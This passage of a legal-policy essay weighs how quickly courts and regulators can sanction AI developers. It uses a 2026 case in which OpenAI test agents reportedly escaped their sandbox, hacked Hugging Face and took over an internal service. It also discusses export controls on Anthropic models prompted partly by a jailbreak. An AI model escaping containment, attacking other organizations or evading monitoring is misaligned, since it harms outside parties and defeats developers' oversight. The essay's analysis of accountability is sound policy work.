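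According to IBTimes UK, California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) adds that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, that Hugging Face's whole security team spent two weeks on repairs, and that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping the test environment.

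Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that, besides money, California wants court orders requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These orders may matter more for deterrence than the penalties, because they would change how OpenAI runs its next test.

On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what Mayes called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. The investigation does not concern the attack on Hugging Face. Mayes did not name the banks or the other companies, and according to Infobae nobody has explained what the agents did inside the banks. The investigation may end without charges.

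The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. It must first decide whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official thought that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is sensible policy, but a developer could fairly complain that it learned of the rule after the escape.

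By early December, several authorities had opened cases and none had reached a decision on the July attack. The wait so far is well within the 16 months that the example allows, but the steps that usually follow could make it longer than that.

### How long contested cases take

The table compares four cases. Two ended with a settlement or a final ruling against technology companies, and two were about whether an agency could impose a penalty the way it had.

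| Case | Start | First result | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI, over a teenager's suicide | Lawsuit, October 2024 | Judge lets most claims proceed, May 2025 | Settlement, January 2026 |
| European Commission against Google, over shopping results | Formal investigation, November 2010 | €2.42 billion fine, June 2017 | Final appeal fails, September 2024 |
| US telecoms regulator against AT&T and Verizon, over location data | Press reports, 2018 | Fines totaling about $104 million, 2024 | Supreme Court ruling, June 2026 |
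| US securities regulator against George Jarkesy, over investor fraud | Agency case, 2013 | $300,000 penalty, 2020 | Supreme Court rejects the procedure, June 2024 |

Megan Garcia's case took 15 months and Google's took nearly 14 years, in large part because Character.AI settled before trial while Google fought to the last court available. Settling leads to a payment sooner, but the parties did not publish the terms. Other chatbot companies therefore learned that the claim had led to a payment, but not how large it was.

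Preliminary questions can also delay a suit for a long time. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was still asking a court to dismiss claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that the law does not recognize them. In Florida's own case, an argument about which court should hear it took up much of the first summer. A federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

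Public nuisance claims have been especially slow. Santa Clara County, California, sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A case about OpenAI's testing should be simpler because it concerns one company and recent events, but the state is relying on a broad legal theory that gives a defendant plenty to dispute.

### What the time buys

Each stage of a case protects the accused from a particular mistake. Notice tells the company which conduct it must explain. Without it, OpenAI might prepare to defend its sandbox and discover at trial that the complaint was about monitoring. Access to evidence lets the company check the other side's account, for example by comparing Hugging Face's server records with its own. The state needs access too, because OpenAI has the 70,000 messages and files its agents posted.

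Expert evidence may take longer in AI cases than in most others. Building inspectors can look up how thick a wall should be, but no accepted rule covers how a developer should react when hacking agents begin to use an internal service as a message board. Each side would therefore hire specialists to argue about what a careful laboratory would have done on 27 June. An appeal can then correct a judge's misunderstanding of the law, which protects both the company and anyone affected by later cases.

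None of this means that every safeguard must come before every sanction. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits, the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things when deciding how much procedure the government owes someone:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely a mistake is, and how far another safeguard would reduce that likelihood;
- what the safeguard would cost the government, including any danger from waiting.

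On this test, a $1 million fine for a late report calls for much less procedure than an order to stop training models. Danger can also justify acting before a hearing. In 1908 the Court ruled that Chicago could seize and destroy food it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court allowed inspectors to immediately close mines that threatened public safety, under a law that required a response within five days when an owner asked for temporary relief.

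### Agency fines and the right to a jury

An agency can often decide faster than a court, but the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, invoked that right against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had investigated him, tried him before its own judge and reviewed that judge's decision itself. That procedure had no jury, the agency could use hearsay, and a court had to accept the agency's findings of fact if enough evidence supported them.

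In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury, mainly because of the penalty's purpose. Money meant to "punish or deter" generally requires a jury, while money that only restores the previous situation may not. So a legislator who openly justifies an AI penalty as a deterrent gives the company its best argument for a jury.

The Supreme Court makes an exception to the jury requirement for what it calls public rights, which include taxes, immigration and some duties that had no counterpart in the old English courts. In 1977 it relied on this exception to let a workplace safety agency impose penalties without a jury. Whether the exception covers a penalty on an AI company depends on the duty the company breached. The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found a telecoms company's duty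 to protect customers' location data too similar to negligence to qualify. A federal penalty for careless testing of an AI model would probably meet the same objection. A penalty for filing an incident report late has a better chance of qualifying, since the old English courts enforced no similar duty.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with that appeals court on another point in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect the location data. Eight of the nine justices upheld the procedure because the orders did not oblige anybody to pay. A company could ignore an order, and the Justice Department then had five years to sue and would have to prove the whole case again to a jury. Until a court ordered payment, the company owed no interest, and the FCC could not hold the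 unpaid order against it.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says Congress could copy this model for other agencies. An AI regulator could then investigate, hear the company and announce a penalty amount within months. But the features that make the procedure constitutional also give companies a financial reason to delay payment. At a 15% discount rate, a company that ignored a $57 million order and paid five years later would cut the order's present value to about $28 million, even if it was certain to lose. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued, though the cost of a trial and the risk to their reputation may persuade some to pay anyway.

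Congress could reduce the delay by letting the agency's own lawyers bring the court case instead of leaving it to the Justice Department, which has other priorities. It could also let the company choose at the start between a quick agency hearing and a jury trial. A company that wanted to clear its name would have a reason to choose the hearing, but one that wanted to delay would not.

A penalty order can deter even if it hasn't been paid. AT&T and Verizon argued that the announcement itself damaged their reputations, and the Court replied that such damage doesn't create a right to a jury. In a study of workplace penalties, Johnson found that press releases changed the behavior of neighboring employers. An agency that published careful findings against an AI developer might have a similar effect before anyone had paid, provided it also published the company's answer.

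The Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial does not apply in state courts. In 2020 California's Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides the government's claims for civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. California's suit against OpenAI can therefore avoid the delay of a jury trial and still get an independent decision.

### Rights of defense in Europe

The European Commission both investigates a company and decides on the fine, much as the SEC did with Jarkesy. Its fines don't need a jury, so EU law protects companies in other ways. Before fining a developer under the AI Act, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. Companies also have a right to see the Commission's file on them, except for confidential material. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand documents and facts but cannot force a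 company to admit an infringement. After the Commission imposes a fine, judges can review all of it.

These rights did not make the Google case quick, but Europe handles the money better while an appeal is pending. A company that challenges a competition fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, and it gets the money back if it wins. Intel paid a €1.06 billion fine in 2009, and the Commission repaid it after judges annulled it in 2022. Thirteen years is far too long to wait for a correct decision, but Intel had already paid, so it had no financial reason to prolong the case.

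### Faster routes and their risks

A legislature can use quick measures where a mistake would be unlikely or easy to correct, and slower, more protective procedures for the rest of the case. The times in the table are rough estimates for a well-run system.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Risk of error | Whether a court can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for a late report | Weeks | Low, if the deadline is clear | Yes, by refund |
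| Daily penalty for disobeying an order | The day after the deadline | Moderate, if compliance is disputed | Yes, by refund |
| Interim order | Days or weeks | Low for a narrow order, high for a broad one | Only for the future |
| Burden of proof on the company | Shortens the trial | Moderate, mainly for companies with poor records | Yes, if the result is only a payment |
| Early partial payment | Months | Low, if the company admits the basic facts | Yes, if the recipient still has the money |
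| Settlement with monitoring | One or two years | Hard to see, because nobody tests the claim | Only if the parties or a judge change the terms |
| Separate fact-finding | A month for first findings | Low, because no penalty follows directly | A report can be corrected, a reputation less easily |

A daily penalty has to exceed what a developer gains from each day it disobeys an order, which depends on how the order affects its business. Putting off a $50 million purchase by one day saves the developer about $20,500 in interest at 15% a year. But if installing the safeguard also delays a release by a month and costs $100 million in profit, each day of release delay it avoids is worth about $3.3 million. A daily penalty of $100,000 would be more than enough in the first case but far too small in the second.

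Even large daily penalties can fail to bring quick compliance. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors technical information about its software. In 2006 it fined the company €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day, for failing to comply, and Microsoft did not fully comply until October 2007. The two sides disagreed about what counted as complete information. An order to "test models safely" would cause the same kind of disagreement, so a daily penalty works better with an order that an inspector can check, such as disconnecting a particular test from the internet.

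**Interim measures.** A court asked for an order before trial has to act on incomplete evidence. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner wrote that the court should grant the order if P × H₁ is greater than (1 − P) × H₂, where P is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, H₁ is the lasting harm to the claimant if the court wrongly refuses the order, and H₂ is the lasting harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it.

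Suppose a state has a 40% chance of winning at trial, and outsiders face $20 million of expected harm before then. Requiring the developer to isolate its tests would cost it $5 million. The judge should order the isolation, because the expected cost of wrongly refusing is $8 million (40% of $20 million), while the expected cost of wrongly ordering it is $3 million (60% of $5 million). Stopping all training would cost the developer $500 million, so the expected cost of wrongly ordering that is $300 million. The judge should refuse to order it unless the expected harm to outsiders is more than $750 million, since 40% of $750 million is $300 million.

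Florida's request is closer to the second order. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that because a statute authorizes the injunction, the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning and does not have to prove irreparable harm separately. This makes sense for stopping a misleading advertisement, which has little value to anyone. It is a weak basis for controlling a company's research, because it removes the comparison that distinguishes a $5 million order from a $500 million one. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from October, mentions the request but no ruling on it.

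A company that wins at trial may not recover the money it lost because of an interim order. Private claimants usually have to post a bond to cover that loss, but governments usually don't. A legislature that makes interim orders easier to obtain should therefore make them narrow and short-lived, and give the company an early hearing to contest them.

European regulators have been cautious about imposing interim measures, which take effect before a case is finished. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* reports that, as of December 2025, the European Commission had used its general power to impose them in competition cases only once. In October 2019, less than four months after opening an investigation into the chipmaker Broadcom, it ordered the company to stop applying certain contract terms. To do this, the Commission only had to find an apparent infringement and a risk of serious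 and irreparable damage.

Making a company prove that it was careful, as discussed in an earlier section, can also shorten a case because it changes who gains from delay. If OpenAI can keep running a dangerous test until it loses, it gains from every postponement. Requiring it to stop the test until it shows an independent examiner that the environment is secure gives it a reason to send its engineers to the examiner quickly. A company with poor records might lose some testing time even though its environment is secure, which is acceptable for one test but not for an entire research program.

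**Early payment.** English judges can order a defendant to pay part of the likely damages before trial if it has admitted liability or is clearly going to lose. This helps a small victim survive a long case, but it does less for deterrence, because most of the award in the example is punitive and has to wait for proof. If the developer paid the $2 billion in compensation after one year and the $6 billion in punitive damages after six, the safeguard would be worth about $32 million, still far below its cost. A court could order the company to set aside the full $8 billion, but that would be hard to defend before any finding of fault.

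Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission in July 2019, agreeing to pay $5 billion and accept new supervision. That was sixteen months after the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, which is fast for a penalty of that size. But the Commission had accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 settlement that already required regular outside assessments of its privacy practices. Monitoring deters only if the monitor looks for the right problem and somebody acts on the findings.

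A settlement also binds only those who sign it. Hindustan Times reports that Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. A developer that settles with some states to finish a case quickly may still face claims from the rest, which lowers what it will offer to settle.

**Separating fact-finding from blame.** American air accident investigators usually publish preliminary facts within about 30 days and a full report in one to two years. Federal law bars claimants from using the investigators' official conclusions about the cause in a damages suit, but they can use many of the underlying facts. Airlines and pilots therefore have less to fear from helping. METR's inquiry into the July attack showed that a few outsiders can establish a good deal about an AI incident within weeks, though OpenAI set the inquiry's scope. A public investigator with a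 right to the company's records would not need its permission.

The separation has to be planned before anyone testifies. Employees may refuse to incriminate themselves, so an investigator may have to promise not to use their answers against them. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress about secret arms sales under such a promise. Appeal judges later set aside his criminal convictions because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. An investigator of AI harms who publicly questioned OpenAI's on-call staff could end a later prosecution of their managers in the same way.

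### The June 2026 export-control order

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government showed how quickly it could restrict an AI company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic said it had to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It switched both models off for everyone the same day.

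The government acted on national security grounds, and the dispute was partly about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had examined a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses of a kind that other widely available systems share. Anthropic's representatives went to Washington to negotiate, and no independent judge decided who was right. On 26 June the government allowed some trusted American organizations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls.

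*Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. A state attorney general might need years of litigation to win promises like these. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said that his staff had analyzed and approved Fable 5 during those weeks, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). The order was a success if judged only by how soon the company acted.

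The suspension could also have been very expensive for a company that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's sales averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of them depended on the two models, 18 days without them would have cost about $160 million, more than 50 times the largest penalty in New York's frontier law. Nobody can return that money or the customers who left during the suspension. Executives and investors also worried that it gave Chinese competitors time to catch up.

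The order was a poor deterrent because other developers could not tell exactly which conduct had caused it. RecentlyHeard reports that industry leaders did not know who was making the decisions, and that the administration had targeted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his views on AI safety and his support for its opponent in the 2024 election. A rival might conclude that it needed better safeguards, or that it needed better relations with the White House. As Rawls argued about random punishment, a threat can't guide people who don't know what triggers it.

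National security may have required the government to act before it heard from Anthropic, but it does not explain why nobody independent heard the company afterward. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a hearing must follow quickly. Anthropic's models were off for longer than 14 days. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, but it could require written reasons within two days, a confidential hearing before a judge within a week, and automatic expiry after two weeks. Those rules would still have allowed the government to act on 12 June.

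### A timetable for an incident like July's

A fair timetable would require more proof the heavier and harder to reverse the sanction is. The dates in the table count from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI made its disclosure, as if the necessary laws had already existed.

| Deadline | Measure | What the authority or victim must show |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2026 | Report to the state and to affected organizations, with fixed and then daily penalties for lateness | The developer had good reason to believe that an incident had happened |
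| 4 August 2026 | Order to preserve records and pause the test concerned, for up to 14 days | Specific evidence of a continuing danger |
| By 18 August 2026 | Hearing, then an order to isolate and monitor similar tests until trial | A good chance of winning, and more harm avoided than caused |
| 21 October 2026 | Public report on the facts, with no finding of blame | Records and interviews that support each finding |
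| July 2027 | Compensation, with interest | The system malfunctioned and caused the loss, unless the company proves that it took reasonable care |
| July 2029 | Civil penalties and punitive damages, with interest | Breach of a clear duty for a penalty, or conscious disregard of a danger for punitive damages, decided by a jury where the law requires one |
| After a full criminal investigation | Conviction of the company or its officers | Serious fault, beyond reasonable doubt |

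The early steps would have been feasible in this case. On 4 August a judge could have relied on OpenAI's own statement that its agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. At the August hearing, the state could have asked about the alarm of 27 June and the agents' takeover of an internal service on 5 July. OpenAI could have ended the order by presenting its repairs and showing that new tests were secure. An order on 18 August would have come more than five weeks before OpenAI's voluntary pause and would have covered hacking tests without stopping the rest of its training.

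If a developer stayed silent, the timetable would start late or not at all, so the penalty for concealment has to be much larger than the penalty for a late report. A smaller developer might also need more than four weeks to prepare for the hearing. A judge could allow more time if the developer kept the disputed test switched off.

July 2029 is still beyond the 16 months that the example allows. Suppose the developer pays the $2 billion in compensation after one year and the remaining $6 billion after three. Without interest, the safeguard would be worth about $43 million to the developer, which would not buy it because it costs $50 million. With simple interest at 10% a year on both parts from the date of the harm, the safeguard would be worth about $53 million, so the developer would have a reason to buy it. A jury would still have three years to decide whether the developer deserved the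 larger payment.
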